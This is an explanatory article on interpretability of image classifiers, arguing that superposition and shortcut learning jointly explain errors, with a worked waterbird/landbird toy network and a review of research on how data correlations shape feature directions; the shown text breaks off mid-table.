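# Why superposition and shortcut learning are not mutually exclusive explanations of vision errors

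## What superposition and shortcut learning each claim about an error

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. Classifiers make some mistakes that a person would hardly ever make, and researchers often explain these by either shortcut learning or superposition. In shortcut learning, the network relies on a cue, such as the background, that happened to go with the label in the training pictures. In superposition, the network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, and the features then interfere with one another. The two explanations concern different parts of how an error comes about, so evidence for one mostly doesn't count against the other. For example, a network can rely on the background and also represent it in a layer where other features interfere with it.

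Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, examined InceptionV1, the network that won the 2014 classification contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They recorded the network's internal activity on a million of these photographs and grouped similar activity together on a map. For each spot on the map, they generated a picture that would produce that kind of activity. The map for "great white shark" contained something that looked like a baseball, so they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. The network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a bigger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

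The team tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images of the relevant class, and the patches changed the label to the intended wrong class in about two out of five images. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that the label wasn't changing just because the patch hid the object. But they tested only one network and warned that some pairs of classes yield no such patch.

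The article attributes the whale error to a "multi-use" detector that responds both to the red stitching on a baseball and to the white teeth and pink mouth of a shark. In a Google research blog post announcing the work under the same title, Carter (2019) described a shortcut in which the network conflates the stitching with the open mouth. That description contains both explanations. "Shortcut" suggests a cue that worked on the training photographs, which presumably included few baseballs beside whales. "Conflates" suggests that two different things share one internal representation, which is close to what people now call superposition. Whether either word fits depends on how the terms are defined.

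### Features, directions and interference

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve, a patch of fur or a dog's snout. Nobody has a fully satisfying definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They tentatively preferred the last.

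The activity of a layer with 500 neurons is a list of 500 numbers, or a point in a 500-dimensional space. The usual hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space, meaning a fixed pattern of relative activity across the neurons. A feature present with strength $a$ adds $a$ times its direction to the layer's activity, and the whole activity is roughly the sum of these contributions. There is a lot of evidence that networks represent many concepts this way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports counterexamples in some models to the stronger claim that networks represent every concept this way.

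A space with 500 dimensions has room for at most 500 directions that are all at right angles to each other. Networks often have more features than dimensions, so some of the features' directions have to overlap. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point to ResNet-18, a standard image network that computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 numbers.

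*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition when their directions overlap and some decoder can still recover the value of each feature to a stated accuracy. Overlap alone isn't enough, because a network that has merged two properties beyond recovery has lost the difference between them and no longer stores two features.

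The cost of overlap is interference. Suppose that a later part of the network reads feature $j$ by projecting the layer's activity $h$ onto the feature's direction $v_j$, and that all directions have length one. Stevinson and colleagues write the result as

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is the interference, which adds up every other active feature's activation times the dot product of its direction and this feature's direction. For directions of length one, the dot product is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. As an invented example, if the stitching and shark-mouth directions have a dot product of 0.3, an image with stitching at strength 2 and no shark gives a shark-mouth readout of 0.6.

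So interference occurs only when the features' directions overlap and the other feature is active on the same image. In an example from Shi and colleagues, three features lie in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, and recovery is perfect. If two features are active at strength 1, each reads as ½, which is half its true value. If all three are equally active, their contributions cancel and all three readouts are 0. Features that are rarely active together can therefore be stored this way with little interference.

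Interference from positive dot products is harder to remove, because a ReLU lets positive numbers through. Networks can learn a negative bias, a fixed amount subtracted before the ReLU, which suppresses small false readings. Gorton and Lewis (2025) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that this works only while the total interference stays small.

The formula above assumes that the network reads each feature along that feature's own direction. A later layer can read along a different direction, and then the relevant overlap is between that direction and the directions of the other features. Two features can therefore overlap heavily with little harm to a particular answer. Some papers, including *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), use "interference" to mean the overlap between feature directions, but explaining a given mistake requires knowing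 how much the readout changed on that image.

### Polysemantic neurons, and how to look for features

Much of the evidence for superposition starts from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. A LessWrong explainer, *what are polysemantic neurons*, describes one that responds to cats and to cars. Researchers who tested neurons like this found that snakes and ferrets don't activate them, which is evidence that they aren't just detecting sleekness.

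Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but so would rotating the feature directions in a layer without superposition. Take a layer with two neurons and two features, cat and car. If cat has direction (1, 0) and car has direction (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees changes cat to (0.71, 0.71) and car to (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron now responds to both cats and cars, so it would look polysemantic to anyone examining the images that activate it. But the dot product of the two directions is still 0.71 × (−0.71) + 0.71 × 0.71 = 0, so reading along the cat direction gives exactly the strength of cat, regardless of the strength of car. The two features fit in two dimensions without interference, so there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues use this rotation to argue for defining superposition by the directions, since rotating the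 layer changes what each neuron responds to but not the dot products.

They also report that polysemantic neurons arise in models with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained network comes from superposition. Inspecting the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron can also mislead, because Bolukbasi and colleagues, whom they cite, found that such inputs form a coherent-looking group about as often for a random direction as for a trained neuron.

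Vision papers don't always distinguish the two ideas. Hollard and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, describe superposition as neurons representing several features at once and equate this with polysemanticity. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) measures superposition between two features by how strongly the same neurons respond to both. The rotated cat and car would score high on such a measure. Shared neurons are weak evidence of superposition, although the networks in these papers may well use it.

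Researchers often look for directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the activity of one layer of the network under study. It does this from a large dictionary of learned directions, usually many more than the layer has neurons, but uses only a few of them for any one input. Researchers then look at the images that activate a dictionary entry and give it a name, such as "stitching". The method can find more directions than a layer has dimensions, which older methods such as principal component analysis cannot. But the entries are estimates. A sparse autoencoder may split one feature of the network into several entries, and Shi and colleagues describe a result by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Finding an entry for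 stitching also doesn't show that the network uses that feature when it labels an image "shark". To test that, researchers have to change the feature inside the network and see whether the label changes.

### Shortcuts, core features and dataset artifacts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard account of shortcuts. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the usual benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. When discussing what a network stores, it's easier to use "shortcut" for the cue behind the rule, which predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. A core feature is the property that defines the class, and it stays predictive. Shortcut learning happens when a network comes to rely on the shortcut, alone or alongside the core feature.

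A dataset artifact is a regularity that comes from how people collected the data rather than from the task. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues may have run into one when they compared the classes "frying pan" and "wok". Pasting noodles into a picture of a frying pan moved the network away from "frying pan", though less effectively than their other patches. They suspected that the training set had more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles. If so, the network can give the wrong answer even if it detects noodles correctly and doesn't confuse them with anything else.

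Artifacts and shortcuts often occur together, but neither implies the other. An artifact can be in a dataset without any network using it. Some shortcuts rely on patterns that exist in the world, not ones introduced by data collection. Whales live in water, for example, but a network that relies on water to recognise them will have trouble with a stranded one.

There is still no single agreed definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, review three lines of work:

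- In work on distribution shift, a shortcut is a feature that gives high accuracy on data like the training data and fails when the distribution changes.
- In causal work, it is a feature whose correlation with the label isn't causal, so that it becomes unreliable once the process behind the data changes.
- In work on robustness, it is a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can break.

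A feature can be causally related to the correct label without being robust to attack. For example, the fine texture of an animal's fur might be causally tied to its species and still be very easy for an attacker to disturb.

Li and colleagues propose their own definition of a shortcut, which compares two features using pairs of images. Their example is a set of handwritten digits in two colours, where the task is to tell low digits from high ones. Each pair scores 1 if the network gives both images the same label and 0 if it doesn't, minus 1 if the true labels agree. $S_{\text{colour}}$ is the average score over all pairs that differ in colour but share a digit group, and $S_{\text{digit}}$ is the average over all pairs that share a colour but differ in digit group. Colour is a shortcut relative to digit if $S_{\text{colour}} < S_{\text{digit}}$, and the size of the shortcut bias is $(S_{\text{digit}}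 - S_{\text{colour}})/2$. A network that uses only colour gives different labels to every pair of the first kind, where the true labels agree, so $S_{\text{colour}} = -1$. It gives the same label to every pair of the second kind, where the true labels differ, so $S_{\text{digit}} = 1$ and the bias is 1, the maximum. A network that uses only digit gets 0 on both scores and has no bias.

This definition is precise and computable, but broad. Li and colleagues prove that if a task has a core feature and the network's accuracy is neither zero nor perfect, then some shortcut feature must exist. Under this definition, the network's own output could be that shortcut feature, so an error caused purely by interference would also count as shortcut learning. "The network used a shortcut" would then be true of practically every fallible classifier and would do little to explain why a particular image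 was misclassified. The narrower sense, which requires someone to name the cue and show that it stopped predicting the label, is more useful for explaining errors.

### Why one explanation rarely rules out the other

With these definitions, the two explanations describe different aspects of an error, so you can't infer one from the other. A shortcut explanation covers which cue the decision rests on and why training favoured that cue, while a superposition explanation covers how the network stores its cues and what disturbs their readout.

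In the whale example, the network may have two features at that layer, stitching and shark mouth, whose directions overlap but which a decoder could still tell apart. That would be superposition. Or it may have a single crude feature, something like "red jagged marks on white", that it uses for both balls and sharks, in which case there would be nothing to superpose. The patch experiments fit both explanations, and choosing between them would require trying to decode stitching and mouth separately from the same layer. Whatever the result, the network could still be relying on a shortcut, a red-and-white pattern that separated sharks from whales in training but fails when the image also contains a baseball.

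The two explanations conflict if someone claims that one mechanism is the only cause. The title of Gorton and Lewis's paper can sound like that claim, because it seems to equate superposition with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network fail. But according to Shi and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that superposition *may* be *a* primary cause. *Shortcuts*, a popular version of Geirhos and colleagues' argument published in The Gradient, claims only that many failures share a root in unintended strategies. Stevinson and colleagues are the most careful, calling superposition sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability and presenting it as an addition to the existing explanations.

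The explanations also conflict if they predict different results for the same intervention, such as widening the crowded layer and retraining the network on the same photographs. If the whale error arose only because the layer had too few dimensions, the error should shrink. If the network had one crude red-and-white feature because training never penalized it for that, the extra dimensions should make little difference. Adding training photographs of baseballs next to whales would be a less decisive test, because new data can change both which cues the network relies on and which directions overlap.

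That last possibility is one of three ways in which the mechanisms can combine.

The simplest way for both explanations to hold is that the network stores a shortcut in superposition. Say it relies on water to recognise whales, and the water direction overlaps with several others. It would make mistakes on whales out of water even if the water direction didn't overlap with any others. The overlap can cause further errors, because other active features can push the water readout up or down. Shortcut learning explains why water affects the answer at all, and interference helps explain why it affects some images more than others.

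The data can also shape which features overlap. Stevinson and colleagues describe a chain in which correlations in the input constrain how features are arranged, the arrangement determines the interference, and the interference determines which small changes to an image will fool the network. A regularity in the training pictures could cause errors this way even if the network never learned to use it as a cue for the label.

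The two explanations combine most closely when the overlap between features is itself the shortcut. Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders to compress records of which words occur together in stretches of text, and found that interference between correlated words can help. "December" and "Christmas" have overlapping directions, so the presence of one helps the model read out the other. A footnote adds that the interference no longer matches the correlations perfectly when those in new data differ from those in training. An image classifier could do the same with water and whales, so that water alone raises the whale readout. This would be useful on photographs like those in the training set but would cause an error on a photograph of an empty sea. The same dot product would then be both the interference and the shortcut, so it would make no sense to attribute the error to one rather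 than the other. The evidence so far comes from word data in small autoencoders, and an image classifier trained on labels might not arrange its features this way.

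## A small network in which a background shortcut is stored in superposition

A network small enough to work out by hand can show how the two mechanisms combine. The one below is an invented example, not a trained network, and its numbers keep the arithmetic short. It classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds, a task researchers often use to study how much real classifiers rely on backgrounds.

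One layer of the network stores six features in four dimensions. The dimensions form two planes with three features each, and the feature directions in both planes are the unit vectors (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). In plane one, (1, 0) represents a water background and (0.6, 0.8) represents a glassy sheen, such as light on a wet roof. In plane two, (1, 0) represents the shape of a waterbird and (0.6, 0.8) represents a post that looks a bit like a waterbird. The third direction in each plane represents a feature that doesn't appear in any of the images below.

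The network reads water and shape, each along its own direction, adds the two readouts, and outputs "waterbird" if the total is above 0.5. Shape is the core feature and water is the shortcut. Suppose all waterbirds in the training photographs are on water and all landbirds are on land. A waterbird on water scores 1 + 1 = 2 and a landbird on land scores 0, so the rule makes no mistakes on plain photographs of either kind.

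How much the features interfere depends on the dot products of their directions. For (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, and for features in different planes it is 0. With $a$ for the strength of each feature, and leaving out the two that never appear, the score is

$$\text{score} = \underbrace{a_{\text{water}} + 0.6\,a_{\text{sheen}}}_{\text{water readout}} + \underbrace{a_{\text{shape}} + 0.6\,a_{\text{post}}}_{\text{shape readout}}.$$

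### Why each plane needs a third feature

The third feature in each plane is needed even though it is never active, because without it the network could avoid the interference with no drawback. If plane one held only water and sheen, the network could read water along (1, −0.75) instead of (1, 0). Water at strength 1 would still give a readout of 1, and sheen would give 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.

With the third feature present, the same readout responds to that feature at 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.2, which is worse than the original problem. No other linear readout can remove the response to both features, because the only vector in the plane at right angles to both (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) is zero. Elhage and colleagues define superposition by this situation, in which the matrix of dot products between the feature directions has no inverse, so no linear map can separate the features.

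A nonlinear decoder can still recover the features most of the time. If the layer's activity in plane one is $(x, y)$, then $x - 0.75|y|$ gives exactly the strength of water, as long as the sheen and the third feature aren't both active. For the sheen alone, it gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. If both are active at strength 1, their activity adds up to (1.2, 0), which no decoder can distinguish from water at strength 1.2. So the layer keeps water and sheen distinguishable if this combination is rare, but the network's final readout doesn't use the difference.

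### Four landbirds

All four test images show landbirds, so the waterbird-shape feature is 0 throughout, and every other feature is either absent or at strength 1.

- Image A has a landbird on water. The water readout is 1 and the shape readout is 0, for a score of 1.0.
- Image B has a landbird on land next to the post. The water readout is 0 and the shape readout is 0.6, for a score of 0.6.
- Image C has a landbird on land with the sheen. The water readout is 0.6 and the shape readout is 0, for a score of 0.6.
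- Image D has a landbird on water next to the post. The water readout is 1 and the shape readout is 0.6, for a score of 1.6.

All four scores are above 0.5, so the network calls all four birds waterbirds.

To find out what each error depends on, we can make two changes to the network, separately and then together. One deletes the water readout from the score, so that only the shape readout counts. The other gives all six features directions at right angles to each other, which takes a layer with six dimensions. Both can be written into the formula. Let $r$ be the weight of the water readout in the score (1 originally, 0 after deletion) and $c$ the dot product of the overlapping directions (0.6 originally, 0 when they are orthogonal). For a landbird, the score is then

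$$r\,a_{\text{water}} + c\,a_{\text{post}} + r\,c\,a_{\text{sheen}}.$$

Image A's score is therefore $r$, image B's is $c$, image C's is $r \times c$ and image D's is $r + c$. Filling in the values gives the whole table, where any score above 0.5 is an error:

| Image of a landbird | Original network | Water readout removed | Six orthogonal directions | Both changes | What the error needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
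| A: on water | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | the shortcut |
| B: on land, with the post | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | the overlap |
| C: on land, with the sheen | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | both |
| D: on water, with the post | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | either one |

Neither change stops the network from recognising waterbirds, because a waterbird's shape readout is at least 1 in every column.

In image A, the network correctly detects the water but wrongly counts it as evidence. It would get image B wrong even if it relied only on shape, because the post registers as shape in the readout. The error in image D is overdetermined, meaning that either cause alone would have produced it. Someone who removed only one cause would see the error persist and might wrongly conclude that this cause played no part.

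The example proves only that a single network, with one set of weights, can make all four kinds of error. It doesn't show how often each kind occurs in trained networks, because the images and overlaps were chosen freely.

### Was it the shortcut or the superposition?

Image C contains no water, but its sheen raises the water readout to 0.6 because the network stores sheen and water in superposition, along overlapping directions. That readout affects the answer because the network uses water as a shortcut, counting it as evidence for a waterbird. Explaining the sheen's effect on the answer therefore requires both superposition and the shortcut.

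Deleting the water readout fixes image C, which supports the shortcut learning explanation, but making the directions orthogonal also fixes it, which supports the superposition explanation. Both fixes work because the score is the product $r \times c$, so setting either factor to zero makes it zero. There is no natural way to divide the 0.6 between the two factors.

Halving either the weight of the water readout or the overlap also corrects the error, because it lowers the output for image C to 0.3. The network misclassifies image C whenever $r \times c$ is above 0.5, so a network that relies heavily on its shortcut can make this error with a smaller overlap than one that relies on it lightly.

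In image C, sheen affects the score only because its feature overlaps with the water feature. The layer holds two features that a decoder can tell apart, and the score has no separate term for sheen. If the network instead used a single "shiny flat surface" feature for both water and wet roofs, sheen would be a second shortcut, and image C would be an ordinary case of relying on the wrong cue.

### Is an overlap of 0.6 realistic?

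The network misclassifies images B and C only because the overlap is larger than the threshold. With an overlap of 0.2, both would score 0.2 and the network would classify them correctly. Image D would score 1.2 and the network would still misclassify it, but deleting the water readout would fix the error, so the error would no longer be overdetermined.

Interference of 0.6 is unremarkable in a layer with four dimensions. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies layers whose feature directions are random, where the typical interference is about $\sqrt{k/d}$ when $k$ features are active in $d$ dimensions. One active feature gives 0.5 in four dimensions but only 0.04 in 512, where it would take about 184 active features to reach 0.6. In a wide layer with random directions, errors like B and C would therefore usually come from many small overlaps adding up, not from a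 single post or wet roof.

Learned directions aren't random, though, and some pairs may overlap much more than chance would suggest. Stevinson and colleagues measured the overlap between the directions that vision transformers, a common type of image network, use to score each class, while varying the number of dimensions just before the final scores. With ten classes, the average size of the overlap was 0.61 in two dimensions and 0.12 in ten. With 100 classes, it was 0.16 in 20 dimensions and 0.06 in 100. So 0.6 is typical only under severe compression. But these are averages over pairs of classes, and the directions for similar classes, such as cat and dog, were closer together. Features in earlier layers, such as water and sheen, may also overlap differently from class directions.

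The same measurements suggest caution about the "six orthogonal directions" column, because a network won't necessarily use the extra room in a wider layer. Stevinson and colleagues found that the learned directions in their small synthetic model became orthogonal once the model had as many dimensions as classes, but some overlap remained in the vision transformers. They also trained transformers on ten classes without any narrow layer and found that strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, squeezed 95% of the variation in a 384-dimensional layer into as few as six dimensions.

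That makes the table hard to reproduce for a real classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition in toy models by changing how often features occurred, but said they had no way to do the same in ResNet-18. We can change the overlap in our small network by hand and leave everything else alone, but retraining a real classifier with a wider layer might also change which cues it relies on.

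### What filtering and further layers would change

Unlike most networks, the example has no nonlinearity between the readouts and the score. Suppose the network subtracts 0.6 from each readout, applies a ReLU, and lowers its threshold to 0.2. Water at strength 1 now contributes 0.4, while the sheen and the post contribute nothing. The network classifies images B and C correctly. Images A and D both score 0.4 and are still misclassified, but image D is now wrong only because of the water. This simple filter therefore removes every error that depended on the overlap and leaves the plain shortcut error unchanged.

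The filter also removes water or waterbird shape at strength 0.6 or less, so the network would miss a faint or partly hidden waterbird on land. It lets interference through when several interfering features are active together. If the sheen and the third feature in plane one are both present at strength 1, the water readout is 1.2, and 0.6 remains after filtering.

Later layers could remove more of the interference. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a network with hand-designed weights in which the interference stays below a small bound with high probability, so that successive ReLU steps remove it. This shows that such a clean-up is possible, but as Shi and colleagues point out about constructions of this kind, training is not guaranteed to find the weights. Training might not find the bird network's weights either.

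There is some evidence from language models that trained networks do something similar. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) slightly rotated the activity at an early layer of six models towards a chosen direction and measured the change near the end of the network. Small rotations had little effect, and the models were more sensitive to rotations towards a single concept, such as gender or wealth, than towards an even mixture of two. This is roughly what we would expect if later layers preserve features and damp everything else, but the researchers couldn't confirm it without knowing the models' true features. An interference of 0.6 is also more than half the strength of a real water background, so it may be too large to count as a small disturbance.

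Depth can also compound errors under a deliberate attack because, as Gorton and Lewis note, false activations in one layer become inputs to the next.

### Would training choose these directions?

In toy models, training tends not to produce large positive overlaps like the ones in the bird network. Elhage and colleagues found that their models tended to use negative overlaps where possible, since a ReLU can remove the interference these cause. When they trained a model to store five features in two dimensions, with each feature absent 90% of the time, the directions formed a pentagon. Neighbouring directions had a dot product of only 0.31, even though that plane is more crowded than either plane in the bird network.

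The bird network could do better without any extra dimensions. For six directions of length one in four dimensions, Shi and colleagues' lower bound on the total squared overlap, counting each pair in both orders, is 3. The bird network's total is 3.19, so by this measure its directions are nearly as spread out as possible. The problem is the sign of the overlaps. If the three directions in each plane were 120 degrees apart, their overlaps would all be negative, and with a ReLU after each readout, images B and C would score 0.

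However, those toy models had to reconstruct every feature, and a classifier doesn't. If wet roofs and bird-like posts hardly appear in the training photographs, training puts little pressure on the network to move them away from water and waterbird shape. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, one feature is present and the other isn't, and the network has to avoid treating the absent one as present, as in images B and C. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the network has to avoid overestimating the strength of one, as with water that has a sheen on it. Toy models seem to learn arrangements that limit simultaneous interference, even if they have a lot of the alternating kind.

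This would suggest keeping water and sheen apart if they often occur together. But a classifier might also benefit from placing them close together, because sheen would then help it detect water, as "Christmas" helped Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders read out "December".

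## How correlations in training data decide which features share directions

A network can store water close to sheen, close to the shape of a waterbird or away from both, depending partly on how often these features occur together in its training data. The clearest evidence comes from small networks that compress simple data, because researchers know every feature in that data and can measure or set the correlations.

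### What the toy model's loss rewards

Elhage and colleagues used a network that squeezes a list of $n$ feature strengths, $x$, into $m$ numbers and then tries to rebuild the list. One matrix, $W$, does both jobs:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of biases. Each feature is absent with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt list, with each feature's error multiplied by its importance $I_i$:

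$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

Importance represents how much a feature would help with a real task. A floppy-ear feature, for example, is very important for classifying dog breeds.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first sum rewards storing features because it shrinks as each feature's direction approaches length one, while the second penalises interference because it grows as directions overlap. In this linear version, storing more features than there are dimensions never helps. With the ReLU, which removes negative interference, storing extra features helps if they are sparse.

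How a network stores five features in two dimensions depends heavily on their sparsity. If every feature is always present, the network gives the two most important ones directions at right angles and drops the other three. If each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stores all five in the pentagon described earlier.

A feature's frequency relative to the others also matters. Elhage and colleagues started with five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, and made one of them rarer. The other features' directions moved towards it, leaving it less room. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer, the best solution dropped it and arranged the remaining four in opposite pairs.

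### Correlated, anti-correlated and merged features

The features in all of those experiments were independent, but real features such as fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together, as do windows and doors. To imitate this, Elhage and colleagues made sets of correlated features that were always present or absent together, though each had its own random strength. They also made anti-correlated sets, in which at most one feature could be present at a time.

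When the network represented two pairs of features in two dimensions, it placed the members of each pair at right angles if they were correlated and in opposite directions if they were anti-correlated. Both results occur because interference between two features adds a lot of error if they always appear together and little if they never do.

When two features are correlated, the model places their directions at right angles if there is room, and next to each other if there isn't. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the model could not keep every pair at right angles, so the directions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. Six independent features would not produce this arrangement.

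Some pairs merged completely. For a merged pair of features $a$ and $b$, the network stored only their main shared component, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and lost the difference between them. When each pair was present less than about 5% of the time, all six features kept their own directions. Between 5% and 15%, one pair merged, and by 25% all three had.

A shortcut and the core feature are correlated in the training data by definition, so these results are relevant to shortcuts. A network might keep water and waterbird shape at right angles in a layer with enough dimensions for all its features, but place them side by side or merge them in a layer with too few, especially since both appear in a large share of bird photographs. This prediction extends a result about tiny autoencoders to image classifiers, however, and Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what generalises to real networks.

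### How much room each feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, asked how training divides a limited number of dimensions among features. They defined the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

which is roughly the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. A feature at right angles to all others has capacity 1, and a feature that the network doesn't store has capacity 0. The capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions.

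In the bird network of the previous section, water has a dot product of 0.6 with each of the other two features in its plane, so its capacity is 1/(1 + 0.36 + 0.36) = 0.581. The sheen and the third feature each have a capacity of 0.695. Together the three features use about 1.97 of the plane's two dimensions.

A feature's marginal benefit is how much a little more capacity for it would reduce the loss. At the best solution, all features that get a fraction of a dimension have the same marginal benefit. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit is still above that common level at capacity 1, and the network ignores it if its marginal benefit is below that level even at capacity 0. Features get fractions only when returns diminish, so that each extra bit of capacity helps less than the one before. With increasing returns, every feature gets a full dimension or nothing.

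Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a small network whose neurons square their inputs and whose task is to compute a weighted sum of squared features. If $v_i$ is the weight of feature $i$ in that sum, its capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\tau} - \frac{2}{k-3},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Here $\tau$ is a threshold set by the total number of dimensions, and $k$ is the kurtosis, which is high for features that are usually absent. The formula applies when $k$ is above 3; otherwise the allocation is all or nothing. Take $k = 11$, which in their setup corresponds to features present about a sixth of the time. A feature with $v_i$ at or above $\tau$ gets a full dimension, one at half of $\tau$ gets 0.375 of a dimension, and one at or below a fifth of $\tau$ gets none.

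Suppose that water, a shortcut for recognizing waterbirds, is visible in almost every training photograph of them, but webbed feet, a core feature, are visible in only a few. Detecting water reduces the loss on many images, so the network would probably represent water with a full dimension. It might represent webbed feet with only a fraction of a dimension, in which case interference from other features would make their readout noisy, or it might not represent them at all.

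That is an inference, not a result from the paper. The worked model assumes independent features that are all equally sparse, whereas water and webbed feet are correlated and differ in how often they're visible. The correlation probably further weakens the network's representation of feet, because a network that detects water already classifies most waterbirds correctly, so detecting feet as well improves its accuracy less. Detecting feet would help more if the training set had many waterbirds on land.

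### When interference helps

In those models, overlap is a drawback, but it lets a network store more features. Prieto and colleagues showed that overlap can also help, using autoencoders trained on words from real text instead of made-up features. They removed very common words, such as prepositions, from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the 10,000 most frequent of the remaining words. Each training sample recorded which of these words occurred in a stretch of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, with a 1 if a word was present and a 0 if it was absent. They used the resulting samples, about 1.6 million in total, to train the same kind of autoencoder as Elhage and colleagues.

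In this autoencoder, the rebuilt value of word $i$ is

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big).$$

The sum is the interference, as in the earlier readout formula. If the words are independent, it is noise. But if word $i$ usually appears with words whose directions are close to its own, the interference is large when the word is present and small when it's absent. The network can then use a short direction for the word because the other words supply the rest of the signal. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

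For the word "Beatles", for example, the network both used constructive interference and filtered out harmful interference. The network barely reconstructed the word when it was the only one in the input, but its R² was above 0.5 on real validation samples. (R² is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a method that always guesses the average.) The surrounding words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the samples containing "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false reading.

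Tight bottlenecks and weight decay both favour storing the main patterns of co-occurrence over keeping every feature separate. To keep features separate and filter out the noise, a network needs directions of about length one, so their total squared length is about equal to the number of features stored. If the network keeps only the main patterns, the total is about equal to the number of dimensions. Weight decay penalises this total, which for 10,000 words in 200 dimensions would be about 200 instead of 10,000. In the experiments, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

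Months that are closer in the calendar occur together more often, so January appears with December and February more than with August. In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, the months' directions formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto their first two principal components. No two of these directions were at right angles, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. The direction for "Christmas" lay near December's, but when all the months were present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled.

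Elhage and colleagues had also studied correlated features but found that they separated or merged rather than forming circles. Prieto and colleagues trace the difference to the structure of the correlations. In the 2022 experiments, features came in pairs, and each pair varied independently of the others. The two features in a pair also had independent strengths, so their difference carried information that their sum did not. A network that kept only the sum put both features on the same point and could no longer tell them apart. In text, by contrast, many words share a few broad patterns, so two dimensions can capture much of how the twelve months vary and still give each month its own angle.

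*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) draws a related distinction between incidental interference, which arises when a network packs together unrelated features that rarely co-occur, and structural interference, which arises when features share dimensions because they are related in the data. The paper describes incidental interference as a compression trick to undo and structural interference as meaningful. For shortcuts, though, structural interference may be more dangerous. Water and waterbirds are correlated in the training photographs, and a network that builds this correlation into its directions will carry it over to photographs where it doesn't hold. Prieto and colleagues mention this mismatch in their footnote.

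### Bird shape and water in one dimension

A hypothetical example with two features shows how much a change in correlations can matter. Suppose that waterbird shape and water each appear in half of the training images, and that 95% of the images contain both or neither. An autoencoder must store both features in one dimension. Its best linear option is to store their sum and reconstruct each feature as half of that sum.

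| Image | Shape | Water | Stored sum | Reconstructed shape | Share of training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 47.5% |
| Landbird on land | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 47.5% |
| Landbird on water | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5% |

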